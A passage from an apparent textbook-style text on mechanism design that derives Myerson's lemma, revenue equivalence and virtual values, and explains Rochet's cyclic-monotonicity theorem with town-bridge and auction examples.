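Marginal monotonicity is still necessary and sufficient, because the expected value is still higher after a high signal than after a low one. But the range of suitable charges narrows as $\delta$ rises, and for $b=1$ it no longer includes zero if a yes raises the chance of building. A resident with a low signal knows that the bridge may still turn out to be worth having, and would say yes if there were no charge.

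## Types on an interval and Myerson's argument

With two types, when Ben reported 20 in the bridge example, any extra charge from 20 to 60 for a high report would have kept Ana honest. Now suppose Ana's value can be any number from 0 to 100. The town still builds when the total exceeds 70, so with Ben at 20 it builds exactly when Ana reports more than 50. If the charge were 45, Ana would overstate a value of 47 to get the bridge, and if it were 55, she would understate a value of 53 to avoid paying. Only a charge of 50, the Clarke-Groves price, keeps her honest at every value. Monotonicity still determines whether suitable payments exist, but the rule now also determines the payments, up to a constant.

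Myerson proved this for auctions in 1981, and economists call the result *Myerson's lemma*. He worked with averages over the other bidders' values, but the argument is easier to follow with the others' reports held fixed.

### From two constraints to one formula

Let Ana's value $v$ lie anywhere between $\underline v$ and $\overline v$, and hold everyone else's reports fixed. Write $q(v)$ for the probability that she gets the good if she reports $v$, and $t(v)$ for her payment. In the notation used so far, $q(v)$ is $f(v,x_{-i})$. An honest report gives her

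$$U(v)=v\,q(v)-t(v).$$

Take a higher value $v'>v$. If Ana's value is $v'$ and she reports $v$, she has the same chance of the good and the same payment as type $v$, but the good is worth $v'-v$ more to her. Her utility is therefore $U(v)+(v'-v)\,q(v)$, and honesty requires

$$U(v')\ge U(v)+(v'-v)\,q(v).$$

Swapping the two values gives the constraint that stops type $v$ from reporting $v'$:

$$U(v)\ge U(v')-(v'-v)\,q(v').$$

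Together, the constraints squeeze the difference in utility between two bounds:

$$(v'-v)\,q(v)\;\le\;U(v')-U(v)\;\le\;(v'-v)\,q(v').$$

Since the lower bound cannot exceed the upper one, $q(v)\le q(v')$. Monotonicity is therefore necessary, for the same reason as with two types.

On an interval, the planner can also apply these bounds to values that are very close together. Divide the range from $\underline v$ to $v$ into $N$ equal steps, write down the bounds for each step and add them up. The middle terms add up to $U(v)-U(\underline v)$. The lower bounds add up to the area of a staircase just below the graph of $q$, and the upper bounds to the area of a staircase just above it. Because $q$ never falls, the two areas differ by exactly the width of one step times $q(v)-q(\underline v)$. On a range of length 1, a hundred steps leave a gap of at most 0.01. As $N$ grows, the gap vanishes,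 and what remains is

$$U(v)=U(\underline v)+\int_{\underline v}^{v}q(s)\,ds.$$

This is the *envelope formula*. It is named after a general principle about optimal choice. When circumstances change slightly, the best attainable payoff changes only by the direct effect, and the change in the choice itself can be ignored. Here the circumstance is Ana's value, and the direct effect of a slightly higher value is $q(v)$, her chance of having the good. Milgrom and Segal (2002), in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets*, showed that the principle holds without any special structure on the set of choices. This matters for mechanism design, where a yes-or-no rule makes $q$ jump.

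Since $t(v)=v\,q(v)-U(v)$, the payments follow at once:

$$t(v)=v\,q(v)-\int_{\underline v}^{v}q(s)\,ds-U(\underline v).$$

The planner can choose only the constant $U(\underline v)$, the utility of the lowest type. Under a monotone yes-or-no rule, $q$ jumps from 0 to 1 at some threshold $z$, so the integral is $v-z$ for every type above the threshold. If the lowest type pays nothing and does not get the good, everyone who gets it pays $z$. Hartline (2013), in *Equilibrium*, calls this threshold the critical value, and for Ana it is her Clarke-Groves price.

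### Why a non-decreasing rule is enough

For the converse, take any non-decreasing $q$ and set the payments by the formula. If Ana's value is $v$ and she reports $r$, the lie costs her

$$U(v)-\big[U(r)+(v-r)\,q(r)\big]=\int_r^v\big(q(s)-q(r)\big)\,ds.$$

If she understates her value, $q(s)$ is at least $q(r)$ everywhere between $r$ and $v$, so the integral is not negative. If she overstates it, $q(s)$ is at most $q(r)$, but the integral runs from $r$ down to $v$, which reverses the sign, so it is again not negative and she cannot gain by lying in either case.

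The payment formula alone would not make honesty optimal. Suppose that values run from 0 to 1 and that the planner uses the decreasing rule $q(v)=1-v$. With $U(0)=0$, the formula implies that the planner pays Ana $v^2/2$. If she reports $r$, she gets $v(1-r)+r^2/2$, which is smallest when she is honest, at $r=v$. With a value of 0.5, for example, she gets 0.375 by being honest and 0.5 by reporting either 0 or 1. The formula ensures only that very small lies make almost no difference to her payoff, which is true at a minimum as well as at a maximum. Monotonicity is also needed to ensure that honesty gives her the maximum.

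Kim Border's *Preliminary notes on auction design* (signed kcb, 2008) describes the same result in terms of convexity. Each report gives Ana a chance $q$ of getting the good at a price $t$, so her utility from that report is a straight line in her value, with slope $q$. Reporting honestly puts her on the highest of these lines at her value. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is convex, so its slope, which is Ana's chance of getting the good, never falls as her value rises.

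The loss from a lie also shows what happens when a rule is only nearly monotone. If a higher report never lowers $q$ by more than $\varepsilon$, the formula's payments ensure that a lie of size $|v-r|$ gains at most $\varepsilon|v-r|$. This is useful for rules too complicated to analyse by hand. *Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026) proposes Myerson's formula as one way to set advertisers' prices. The paper tests in experiments how close its allocation rule is to monotone and how close the resulting prices come to making honest bids optimal, but it does not prove that the rule is monotone.

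### The same proof with averages

Now let the others' reports vary again, and let $q(v)$ stand for the interim probability $\bar f_i(v)$ and $t(v)$ for the average payment $\bar t_i(v)$. If types are independent, the Bayes-Nash constraint has the same form as the constraint with the others' reports fixed. Swapping two types gives $\bar f_i(v)\le\bar f_i(v')$, the same bounds squeeze the difference in utility, and the same integral gives the payments. The converse carries over too. One proof therefore gives both characterisations:

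| | Dominant strategies | Bayes-Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| What must not fall as $v$ rises | $f(v,x_{-i})$, for every $x_{-i}$ | $\bar f_i(v)$ |
| What the rule determines | the payment for every $x_{-i}$ | the average payment |
| What the planner can still choose | a constant for each $x_{-i}$ | one constant, and how payments vary around their average |

Hartline presents both results and derives the dominant-strategy version from the Bayes-Nash version. The last row of the table shows why Ana's Clarke-Groves payments and their averages implemented the same rule in Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

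### What the argument assumes

The proof relies on *linear values*, meaning that two types that make the same report differ in utility by exactly $(v'-v)\,q$. This holds if the good is worth $v$ per unit and $q$ is the expected number of units, which could be a probability or the number of clicks on an advertisement. Myerson's model also lets other bidders' information change the object's value to a bidder, as long as the adjustment does not depend on that bidder's own estimate. The adjustment is then the same for both types, so it cancels when their utilities are subtracted.

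The types must also form a connected interval for the rule to determine the payments. Suppose Ana's value lies either between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, and the planner provides the good only to types in the upper group. Ana will report truthfully at any price from 1 to 2, because there are no types in the gap who would be tempted to lie. Monotonicity is still the right test for whether a rule can be implemented. *Foundations of Platform-Assisted Auctions* (2025) therefore states Myerson's lemma with upper and lower bounds on the difference in payments instead of a single formula, so that it also covers discrete values.

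*Independence* matters only for the version with averages, where every type must face the same menu. Myerson gives an example with two bidders who each value an object at 10 or 100. Both values are 10 with probability $1/3$, both are 100 with probability $1/3$, and each mixed case has probability $1/6$. If the values were independent, a bidder with value 100 would have to get more expected utility than a bidder with value 10, by at least 90 times the low bidder's chance of winning. With these correlated values, however, Myerson constructs an auction in which the object always goes to a bidder with the highest value, honesty is an equilibrium, and both types get zero expected utility. The seller collects the object's entire expected value, which is 70.

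The auction achieves this with a side bet. A bidder who reports 10 must pay 30 if the other reports 100, and receives 15 if the other reports 10. A bidder whose value is 10 thinks the other's value is 10 with probability $2/3$, so the bet breaks even on average. A bidder whose value is 100 thinks this probability is only $1/3$, so the bet loses 15 on average. That loss cancels the gain from buying the object at a lower price. If values were independent, both types would have the same beliefs, so any bet would have the same expected payoff for both.

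### A rule with a constant interim probability

The two conditions can differ greatly when types lie in an interval. Suppose Ana's value $v_1$ and Ben's value $v_2$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The town builds if the fractional part of $v_1+v_2$ exceeds $1/2$, so it builds when the total is 0.8 or 1.8 but not when it is 0.3 or 1.3.

Whatever Ana reports, the fractional part of her report plus Ben's value is uniform between 0 and 1. Her interim probability is therefore always $1/2$, so the rule is marginally monotone. The formula gives an average payment of $v/2-v/2-U(0)=-U(0)$, the same for every type. The planner can charge nothing, because every report gives Ana the same chance.

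However, the rule is not monotone when Ben's report is fixed. If Ben reports 0.3, the town builds when Ana's report is between 0.2 and 0.7, but not when it is higher. No payment can make honesty a dominant strategy, because the extra charge for building would have to be at most 0.5 for Ana to be willing to report a value of 0.5, and at least 0.8 to keep her from understating a value of 0.8.

This rule leaves Ana indifferent between all reports, but the gap does not depend on indifference. Suppose the town uses the fractional-part rule with probability $3/4$, and with probability $1/4$ builds if $v_1+v_2$ exceeds 1. Ana's interim probability is $3/8+v/4$, which rises with her value, and the formula gives an expected payment of $v^2/8$ if the lowest type pays nothing. Reporting $r$ instead of $v$ lowers her expected payoff by $(v-r)^2/8$, so truthful reporting is strictly best. But if Ben reports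 0.3, raising her report from just below 0.7 to just above it lowers the probability of building from $3/4$ to $1/4$.

The fractional-part rule is not attractive to a planner. Each resident has the bridge half the time whatever their value, so the expected total value to residents is $1/2$, the same as from tossing a coin, which is also monotone.

### First-price and second-price auctions

In an auction, the rule assigns each bidder a separate probability of winning instead of making one decision for everybody, but each bidder's incentives have the same form. Suppose that two bidders have independent values, uniform between 0 and 1, and that the object goes to the bidder with the higher value. A bidder with value $v$ then wins with probability $v$, so $q(v)=v$. If a bidder with a value of zero pays nothing, the formula gives an average payment of

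$$v\cdot v-\int_0^v s\,ds=\frac{v^2}{2}.$$

This calculation does not mention how the auction works, so every format with this outcome must charge each type the same amount on average.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the other's bid. A bidder's own bid does not affect the price she pays if she wins, so honest bidding is a dominant strategy. A bidder with value $v$ wins with probability $v$ and then pays $v/2$ on average, because the loser's value is uniform between 0 and $v$. Her average payment over wins and losses is therefore $v^2/2$.

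In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid. An honest bid would leave the winner with no gain, so bidders bid less than their values. Hartline uses the payment formula to work out how much less. If the bidder with the higher value still wins, a bidder with value $v$ pays their bid with probability $v$. Their expected payment is $v^2/2$, so the bid must be $v/2$. This is an equilibrium because, if the other bidder bids half their value, a bid of $b\le 1/2$ wins with probability $2b$ and gives an expected utility of $2b(v-b)$, which is largest at $b=v/2$. The same method gives an equilibrium bid of $v^2/2$ in the all-pay auction, where both bidders pay their bids.

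The table shows what a bidder with a value of 0.8 pays in each format.

| Other bidder's value | Second-price | First-price | All-pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Average over all values | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Averaging $v^2/2$ over all values gives $1/6$ per bidder, so the seller's expected revenue is $1/3$ in all three formats. This is an instance of *revenue equivalence*. Myerson's theorem states that who gets the object in each case and the utilities of the lowest types together determine the seller's expected revenue. William Vickrey had already found that several standard auctions raise the same revenue, which Myerson obtains as a corollary.

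The theorem applies to particular equilibria rather than to auction formats as a whole. Hartline points out that the second-price auction has another equilibrium, in which one bidder always bids 1 and the other always bids 0. The first bidder always wins and pays nothing, so revenue is zero. This does not contradict the theorem, because the object no longer always goes to the bidder with the higher value.

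Giving the object to the bidder with the higher value is a monotone rule, so it is implementable both in dominant strategies and in Bayes-Nash equilibrium. With first-price payments, however, truthful reporting is optimal only on average over the other bidder's possible values. In the direct version of the first-price auction, the winner pays half of the value they report. If a bidder with a value of 0.8 learned that the other had reported 0.2, they would report slightly more than 0.2 and pay about 0.1 instead of 0.4.

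### Virtual values

A seller who wants to raise as much money as possible must choose both a rule and payments. Since the rule determines the payments, the problem reduces to choosing the rule. Let $G(v)$ be the probability that a bidder's value is at most $v$, and let $g(v)$ be the corresponding density. By the payment formula, the bidder's expected payment is

$$\int_{\underline v}^{\overline v} v\,q(v)\,g(v)\,dv-\int_{\underline v}^{\overline v}\left(\int_{\underline v}^{v}q(s)\,ds\right)g(v)\,dv-U(\underline v).$$

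The double integral counts $q(s)$ once for every type above $s$, and the probability of such a type is $1-G(s)$. It therefore equals $\int q(s)\,(1-G(s))\,ds$, and the expected payment becomes

$$\int_{\underline v}^{\overline v}\varphi(v)\,q(v)\,g(v)\,dv-U(\underline v),\qquad\text{where}\quad \varphi(v)=v-\frac{1-G(v)}{g(v)}.$$

The number $\varphi(v)$ is the bidder's *virtual value*. If the seller raises type $v$'s chance of winning, that type will pay $v$ more per unit of added probability. But every higher type could then gain by imitating type $v$, so the seller has to offer all of them better terms. The second part of $\varphi$ measures the revenue the seller loses by doing so.

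If the seller leaves the lowest types no surplus, expected revenue equals the expected virtual value of the winner. To maximise it, the seller gives the object to the bidder with the highest virtual value, and keeps it if every virtual value is negative. For values uniform between 0 and 1, $\varphi(v)=2v-1$, which is negative below $1/2$, so the best auction for two such bidders is a second-price auction with a minimum price of $1/2$. It raises $5/12$ on average, compared with $1/3$ without the minimum price, although a quarter of the time the seller keeps an object that both bidders value. The minimum price solves $\varphi(v)=0$, so it does not depend on the number of bidders. With a single bidder, it is the best fixed price.

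A bidder with a lower value can also have the higher virtual value and win. Suppose Ana's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and Ben's is uniform between 0 and 2, so their virtual values are $2v-1$ and $2v-2$. If Ana's value is 0.8 and Ben's is 1.2, her virtual value is 0.6 and his is 0.4. Ana wins and pays 0.7, the lowest value at which she would still have won. Myerson explains that this discrimination discourages bidders who may have very high values from understating them.

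The resulting rule must still be monotone. This holds if $\varphi$ increases with $v$, which Myerson calls the *regular* case. A higher report then never turns a winner into a loser, whatever the others report. If $\varphi$ decreases over some range, the seller must first modify the rule by a procedure called ironing. Myerson required only that truthful reporting be an equilibrium, but his optimal auction makes it a dominant strategy if bidders' values depend only on their own information. The payments for a given rule do not depend on the densities, so a seller who misjudges the distribution may lose revenue but gives bidders no reason to lie.

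The revenue formula applies to any equilibrium of any mechanism in this setting, and *Characterizing Off-Chain Influence Proof Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (2025) states it in that general form in a study of transaction fees. It also explains why the town could not cover the cost of its bridge. Suppose that the bridge costs 1, that two residents have independent values uniform between 0 and 1, and that the town builds whenever their total value exceeds the cost. If each resident must be willing to take part after learning their own value, the most that the town can collect on average is

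$$\mathbb E\big[(2v_1-1+2v_2-1)\,f(v_1,v_2)\big]=\frac13.$$

The town builds half the time, so its expected cost is $1/2$, but the Clarke-Groves payments raise only $1/3$ in expectation. No other payments can cover the expected cost, even if honesty only has to be best on average.

### Values that are not linear

Many decisions concern a quantity, such as how much water to supply to a farm, and the farmer's type may affect the value of the first litre differently from the value of the thousandth. Let $h(y,v)$ be the value of the amount $y$ to type $v$, so that utility is $h(y,v)-t$, and let $y(v)$ be the amount the rule assigns to a report of $v$. Myerson's argument still works if higher types are always willing to pay more for an increase in $y$. This is the *single-crossing* or Spence-Mirrlees condition, which Rochet (2024), in *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years*, traces to Michael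 Spence's work on signalling and James Mirrlees's work on mechanism design in the early 1970s.

Adding the constraints for two types $v'>v$ again cancels the payments, and leaves

$$h(y(v'),v')-h(y(v),v')\;\ge\;h(y(v'),v)-h(y(v),v).$$

The higher type must value the change from $y(v)$ to $y(v')$ at least as much as the lower type does. Under single crossing, this means that $y(v')$ cannot be smaller than $y(v)$. If $h$ is smooth, the envelope formula becomes

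$$U(v)=U(\underline v)+\int_{\underline v}^{v}h_v(y(s),s)\,ds,$$

where $h_v$ is the rate at which the value of a given amount rises with the type. In the linear case, $h(y,v)=vy$ and $h_v$ is simply $y$. For the converse, the cost of reporting $r$ instead of $v$ is the integral from $r$ to $v$ of $h_v(y(s),s)-h_v(y(r),s)$. Single crossing makes $h_v$ rise with $y$, so this cost is never negative if $y(v)$ is non-decreasing.

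Without single crossing, monotonicity may be the wrong test of implementability. Suppose a high type values a first unit at 9 and a second at 1, while a low type values them at 6 and 2. A rule that gives the high type one unit and the low type two can be implemented by charging between 1 and 2 for the second unit. The monotone rule, which gives the high type two units and the low type one, cannot be implemented, because the charge for the second unit would have to be at least 2 to deter the low type and at most 1 for the high type to accept it.

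When types lie on a line and single crossing holds, the planner also does not need to check longer chains of types. Rochet notes that cyclic monotonicity, the general condition for implementability, then reduces to the requirement that higher types get more. *Convex Choice* (2024) likewise calls it a familiar result that comparing types in pairs is enough in one dimension.

In *The Converse Envelope Theorem*, Sinander (2022) proved that under single crossing and some regularity conditions, any increasing rule is implementable even when utility is not quasi-linear. Outcomes need not be numbers, but they must have a suitable order. In the proof, he chooses payments that satisfy the envelope formula, shows that small lies then bring no first-order gain, and uses single crossing to rule out gains from large ones. He applies the theorem to a seller of information, who can implement any rule that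 gives higher types more informative signals.

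## Many-dimensional types: comparing pairs and comparing cycles

Suppose the town can run a ferry, build a bridge or do nothing. Ana's type is now a list of three numbers, her value for each outcome. If one possible type has a higher value for the ferry but a lower value for the bridge than another, neither is the higher type, so we can no longer ask whether a higher report ever lowers the chance of building.

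Two conditions replace ordinary monotonicity. Weak monotonicity compares types two at a time and is necessary for implementability. Cyclic monotonicity compares types around cycles of any length and is both necessary and sufficient. Checking pairs is much easier than checking cycles, so it is useful to know when weak monotonicity is also sufficient for implementability.

As before, we hold the others' reports fixed and consider one agent at a time, so the results apply to dominant strategies. Type $v$ values outcome $a$ at $v(a)$. When Ana reports $v$, the rule selects outcome $f(v)$ and she pays $t(v)$.

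### Comparing two types

Honesty is best for types $v$ and $v'$ only if neither gains by reporting the other:

$$v(f(v))-t(v)\ge v(f(v'))-t(v'),\qquad v'(f(v'))-t(v')\ge v'(f(v))-t(v).$$

Adding the two constraints cancels the payments and leaves

$$v'(f(v'))-v'(f(v))\;\ge\;v(f(v'))-v(f(v)).$$

This is *weak monotonicity*, or W-Mon. If changing her report from $v$ to $v'$ switches the town from the ferry to the bridge, the bridge's advantage over the ferry must be at least as large for $v'$ as for $v$.

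In one dimension, the condition reduces to the familiar one. If outcome $a$ gives Ana a quantity $q(a)$ worth $x$ per unit, then $v(a)=x\,q(a)$. Writing $q(x)$ for the quantity that goes with a report of $x$, the inequality becomes

$$(x'-x)\big(q(x')-q(x)\big)\ge 0,$$

so a higher type never gets less.

For lotteries, let $q(v)$ be the list of probabilities that the rule assigns to the outcomes. The expected value of the lottery to type $v$ is then the dot product $v\cdot q(v)$, which multiplies each value by its probability and adds the results. Weak monotonicity becomes

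$$(v'-v)\cdot\big(q(v')-q(v)\big)\ge 0.$$

Geometrically, the change in the lottery must never point more than 90 degrees away from the change in the type.

### Three types with no suitable payments

Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues (2006), in *Weak monotonicity characterizes deterministic dominant-strategy implementation*, give an example with three types and three outcomes. The example applies to the town if the outcomes are nothing, a ferry and a bridge.

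| Ana's type | Value of nothing | Value of ferry | Value of bridge | The rule selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 55 | 70 | nothing |
| B | 0 | 60 | 85 | ferry |
| C | 0 | 40 | 75 | bridge |

Every pair of types passes. The ferry is worth 60 to type B and 55 to type A. The bridge is worth 35 more than the ferry to type C, and 25 more to type B. The bridge is worth 75 to type C and 70 to type A.

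Yet no payments make every type report truthfully. Suppose type A pays nothing. The ferry must then cost at least 55, or type A would report B. The bridge must cost at least 25 more than the ferry, or type B would report C. So the bridge must cost at least 80, but type C values it at only 75 and would therefore report A.

Suppose the three types are equally common in a large population, and everyone of type A reports B, everyone of type B reports C and everyone of type C reports A. The planner receives the same mix of reports as if everyone were honest, and so collects the same total payment. But for every three people, one of each type, the total value of the outcomes rises from $0+60+75=135$ to $55+85+0=140$. Whatever the payments are, at least one type must therefore gain by lying. Rahman (2011) generalizes this idea in *Detecting Profitable Deviations*, showing that a rule is implementable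 if and only if lies that are almost undetectable are also almost unprofitable.

### Rochet's theorem and shortest paths

Jean-Charles Rochet found the general condition in 1987. To see how it works, draw a point for each type and an arrow from every type $s$ to every other type $v$. Give the arrow the length

$$\ell(s,v)=v(f(v))-v(f(s)),$$

which is the value that type $v$ loses, before payments, by reporting $s$. Type $v$ has no reason to report $s$ if and only if

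$$t(v)-t(s)\le \ell(s,v).$$

The length of the arrow is therefore the most that $v$ can pay beyond what $s$ pays. If the length is negative, $v$ must pay less than $s$.

A rule satisfies *cyclic monotonicity* if no cycle of arrows has a negative total length. That is, for any finite list of types $v_1,\dots,v_m$, with $v_{m+1}=v_1$,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{m}\ell(v_k,v_{k+1})\ge 0.$$

Weak monotonicity is the case $m=2$. Rochet's theorem states that a rule is implementable if and only if it satisfies cyclic monotonicity.

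Adding up the incentive constraints around a cycle proves necessity. The payments cancel, as they do for a pair, so the cycle's total length must be at least zero.

For sufficiency, choose any type $s_0$ and let $t(v)$ be the length of the shortest path from $s_0$ to $v$. With infinitely many types, there may be no shortest path, and $t(v)$ is then the greatest lower bound on the lengths of all finite paths from $s_0$ to $v$. $t(v)$ is finite because adding the arrow from $v$ back to $s_0$ turns any such path into a cycle. The cycle's length is not negative, so no path from $s_0$ to $v$ is shorter than $-\ell(v,s_0)$.

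These payments satisfy every incentive constraint. We can reach $v$ by taking a path to $s$ whose length is as close to $t(s)$ as we like, then the arrow from $s$ to $v$. Since $t(v)$ is at most the length of any path to $v$, we get $t(v)\le t(s)+\ell(s,v)$, which is the constraint that stops $v$ from reporting $s$.

In the example, the arrows from A to C, from C to B and from B to A have lengths 75, $-25$ and $-55$, which sum to $-5$. Each trip around this cycle shortens a path by 5, so there is no shortest path, and no payment schedule makes honesty optimal for all three types. If type C valued the bridge at 80 instead of 75, the cycle would have length zero. The shortest path from A to C would then be the direct arrow, with length 80, and the shortest path from A to B would go through C, with length $80-25=55$. Charging 55 for the ferry and 80 for the bridge would make honesty optimal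 for all three types.

When the starting type pays nothing, shortest paths give the highest payments that implement the rule, because any payments that implement it must satisfy the limits along every path. Other payments may also work.

Rochet notes that his theorem assumes nothing about preferences except quasi-linearity. It extends a result by Tyrrell Rockafellar, which covers the case where utility is linear in the type, as it is with lotteries. In that case, a rule satisfies cyclic monotonicity if and only if there is a convex function $U$ such that $q(v)$ is a slope of $U$ at every $v$. This function gives Ana's utility from reporting honestly. Border (2019), in *Monotone mappings*, proves Rockafellar's result with a construction like the shortest-path one, and compares it to recovering a function from its derivative by adding up many small steps.

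With one dimension, the slope condition is just monotonicity. With several, the slope has one component for each outcome, and the components must also be consistent with one another. Rochet's original paper, *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context* (1987), expresses this as a symmetry condition. If the rule is smooth, the effect of the bridge's value on the probability that the ferry is chosen must equal the effect of the ferry's value on the probability that the bridge is chosen.

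### A rotation that passes every pair

A rule can violate this symmetry and still pass every comparison of two types. Let $v=(v_1,v_2)$ be Ana's values for the ferry and the bridge, and let doing nothing be worth zero. Either value may be negative, for example if the ferry would be noisy. Her possible types form a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin.

Let $R$ rotate every point anticlockwise by 80 degrees, and let $q(v)=Rv$. Some entries of $Rv$ are negative and so cannot be probabilities. To get probabilities, the planner could run the ferry with probability $1/3$ plus a fifth of the first entry, build the bridge with probability $1/3$ plus a fifth of the second, and otherwise do nothing. This rescaling divides the length of every cycle by five without changing its sign, so it is enough to test $Rv$.

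Every pair of types passes. Rotating two types also rotates the difference between them, so

$$(v'-v)\cdot(Rv'-Rv)=|v'-v|^2\cos 80^\circ\approx 0.17\,|v'-v|^2\ge 0.$$

Take three types $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ on the edge of the disc, each 120 degrees anticlockwise from the one before. An honest report gives type $v_2$ a value of $\cos 80^\circ\approx 0.17$. The lottery meant for $v_1$ is only 40 degrees away from $v_2$, so reporting $v_1$ gives a value of $\cos 40^\circ\approx 0.77$. For $v_2$ to report honestly, it must therefore pay at least 0.59 less than $v_1$. By the same argument, $v_3$ must pay at least 0.59 less than $v_2$, and $v_1$ at least 0.59 less than $v_3$. No payments can satisfy all three conditions, because they would have to fall at every step around the cycle and still return to their starting value.

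In terms of the whole cycle,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{3}q(v_k)\cdot(v_{k+1}-v_k)=3\,(\cos 40^\circ-\cos 80^\circ)\approx 1.78.$$

This sum is the length of the cycle with its sign reversed, so implementability requires it to be at most zero.

The matrix of the rotation shows how the rule violates symmetry:

$$R\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.17&-0.98\\0.98&0.17\end{pmatrix}.$$

A higher value for the bridge makes the ferry less likely, but a higher value for the ferry makes the bridge more likely. Border cites a remark by Rockafellar that any linear rule with an asymmetric matrix fails on some cycle, even if it passes on every pair.

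Finding a violation may require a long cycle. For a rotation by $\theta$ degrees and $n$ types spaced evenly around the circle, the sum is $n\big(\cos(360^\circ/n-\theta)-\cos\theta\big)$, which is positive if $n > 180/\theta$. A rotation by 10 degrees passes this test with 18 types but fails with 19.

### When pairs are enough

Comparing pairs of types is often sufficient if the rule uses finitely many outcomes and the set of possible types is large. The rotation rule uses infinitely many lotteries, and the ferry example has only three possible types.

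Bikhchandani and colleagues proved this for deterministic rules on domains they call *rich*. A domain is a set of possible types, and it is rich if it contains every list of non-negative values that respects a given partial ranking of the outcomes. For instance, suppose each bidder in an auction of several objects values a bundle at least as much as any smaller bundle it contains. The domain is rich if it contains every list of non-negative values with this property.

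The proof is short when there is no ranking and every list of non-negative values is possible. Choose any outcome $z$ and set its price to zero. For every other outcome $a$, let the price be the largest amount by which any type that gets $z$ prefers $a$ to $z$. (If there is no largest amount, use the least upper bound.) At these prices:

- A type that strictly prefers some other outcome to $z$ does not get $z$, because of how the prices are set.
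- A type that strictly prefers $z$ to $a$ does not get $a$. By weak monotonicity, the advantage of $a$ over $z$ is at least as large for every type that gets $a$ as for every type that gets $z$.

Suppose that some type $v$ gets the ferry but prefers the bridge at these prices. The two facts above imply that neither the ferry nor the bridge is $z$. Consider a type $v'$ that differs from $v$ only in its values for the ferry and $z$. It values the ferry slightly more, and it values $z$ enough more that, at these prices, it ranks $z$ above the ferry but below the bridge. This type cannot get the ferry, because it prefers $z$, and it cannot get $z$, because it prefers the bridge. It must therefore get an outcome that both types value equally. But $v'$ values the ferry more than $v$ does, so the switch away from the ferry violates weak monotonicity.

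The proof works only if $v'$ is one of the possible types. With only types A, B and C, there is no such intermediate type. Bikhchandani and colleagues also prove the result for some bounded domains, including auctions of identical units in which each extra unit is worth less than the one before.

In 2005, Michael Saks and Lan Yu extended the theorem to all convex domains, where any average of two possible types is also possible. *Monotonicity and Implementability* (Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues, 2010) then showed what happens when the planner can also use lotteries. Comparing pairs of types is enough for every rule with finitely many lotteries if and only if the domain is convex, or becomes convex once all its limit points are added.

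The rotation rule is defined on a convex disc, so the failure must come from the infinite number of lotteries. Suppose the planner rounds the probabilities to whole percentages. The rule then has finitely many lotteries, but the three-type cycle still fails because the rounding is too small to change its sign. By the theorem, some pair of types must therefore fail as well. The two types in such a pair lie on either side of a rounding threshold. For example, two nearly identical types can have the same ferry probability, while the one that values the bridge slightly less has a bridge probability one percentage point higher.

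*Characterizing Implementable Allocation Rules in Multi-dimensional Environments* proves that, even with infinitely many lotteries, a rule on a convex domain is implementable if and only if it is implementable on every two-dimensional convex part of that domain. If the number of outcomes is finite and values change continuously with the type, it is enough to check the one-dimensional parts.

Allowing lotteries matters because a seller of several goods may earn more by using them. Rochet describes a result by Gregory Pavlov for two goods whose values are independent and uniform between $c$ and $c+1$. If $c$ is between 0 and 0.77, the best menu lets the buyer choose nothing, both goods, or either good for sure with a chance of the other. This menu has only four options, so comparing pairs of types is enough. But for some distributions of values, the best menu has infinitely many options. Lotteries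 also arise in Bayes-Nash equilibrium, because averaging over the others' types can turn a deterministic rule into one with a continuum of probabilities.

### Borders between outcomes

Suppose the rule has finitely many outcomes. Types with the same outcome must pay the same price, or those paying more would imitate the type that pays least. The planner therefore needs only one price per outcome, and the graph's nodes can be outcomes instead of types. Cuff, Hong and colleagues, in *Dominant strategy implementation with a convex product space of valuations*, state the cycle condition for this smaller graph, which they call the allocation graph.

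Kushnir and Lokutsievskiy (2021), in *When is a monotone function cyclically monotone?*, colour the map, in effect, by outcome. For outcomes $a$ and $b$, they define

$$\ell_{ab}=\inf_{v:\,f(v)=a}\big(v(a)-v(b)\big),$$

the smallest advantage of $a$ over $b$ among the types that get $a$. The price of $a$ can exceed the price of $b$ by at most this amount.

Where the regions for $a$ and $b$ touch, a type on the border is indifferent between the two outcomes. The difference between their prices must therefore equal the difference between their values for that type, so $\ell_{ab}=-\ell_{ba}$. If the regions for $a$, $b$ and $c$ meet at a single type, that type's values determine all three price differences, and $\ell_{ab}+\ell_{bc}+\ell_{ca}=0$. A longer cycle of neighbouring outcomes also has length zero if such triangles can cover it, because the lengths in opposite directions along each shared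 side cancel.

Kushnir and Lokutsievskiy use a version of the nerve theorem, a result from algebraic topology, to show that such a covering exists if the region for each outcome is connected and the domain has no holes, meaning that any loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the domain. For outcomes whose regions do not touch, they also need a condition they call *local-to-global*, which requires the arrow between two such outcomes to be at least as long as some path through neighbouring outcomes. Every cycle then has length at least zero. Convex domains satisfy all these conditions.

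Ashlagi and colleagues construct an example that shows what can go wrong if there is a hole. Types are points $(v_1,v_2)$ in the plane, except for the interior of the triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1/2,1/2)$. The rule has three outcomes, $X=(0,0)$, $Y=(0,1)$ and $Z=(-1/2,1/2)$, where the two numbers are quantities of two goods. (Rescaling turns them into probabilities.) Three borders extend outwards from the corners of the triangle:

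| Border | Location | What indifference requires |
|---|---|---|
| between $X$ and $Y$ | $v_2=0$, to the right of the triangle | $Y$ costs the same as $X$ |
| between $X$ and $Z$ | $v_1=v_2$, below the triangle | $Z$ costs the same as $X$ |
| between $Y$ and $Z$ | $v_1+v_2=1$, above the triangle | $Y$ costs $1/2$ more than $Z$ |

Each border is consistent with weak monotonicity, but the three price requirements cannot all be met. If the type space had no hole, the rule would also have to assign outcomes to the types inside the triangle, and any assignment of finitely many outcomes there would violate weak monotonicity for some pair of types.

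Ashlagi and colleagues adapt this construction to any two-dimensional domain whose closure is not convex. In three or more dimensions they need a more complicated construction, because on some non-convex domains, such as the surface of a sphere, every loop can shrink to a point.

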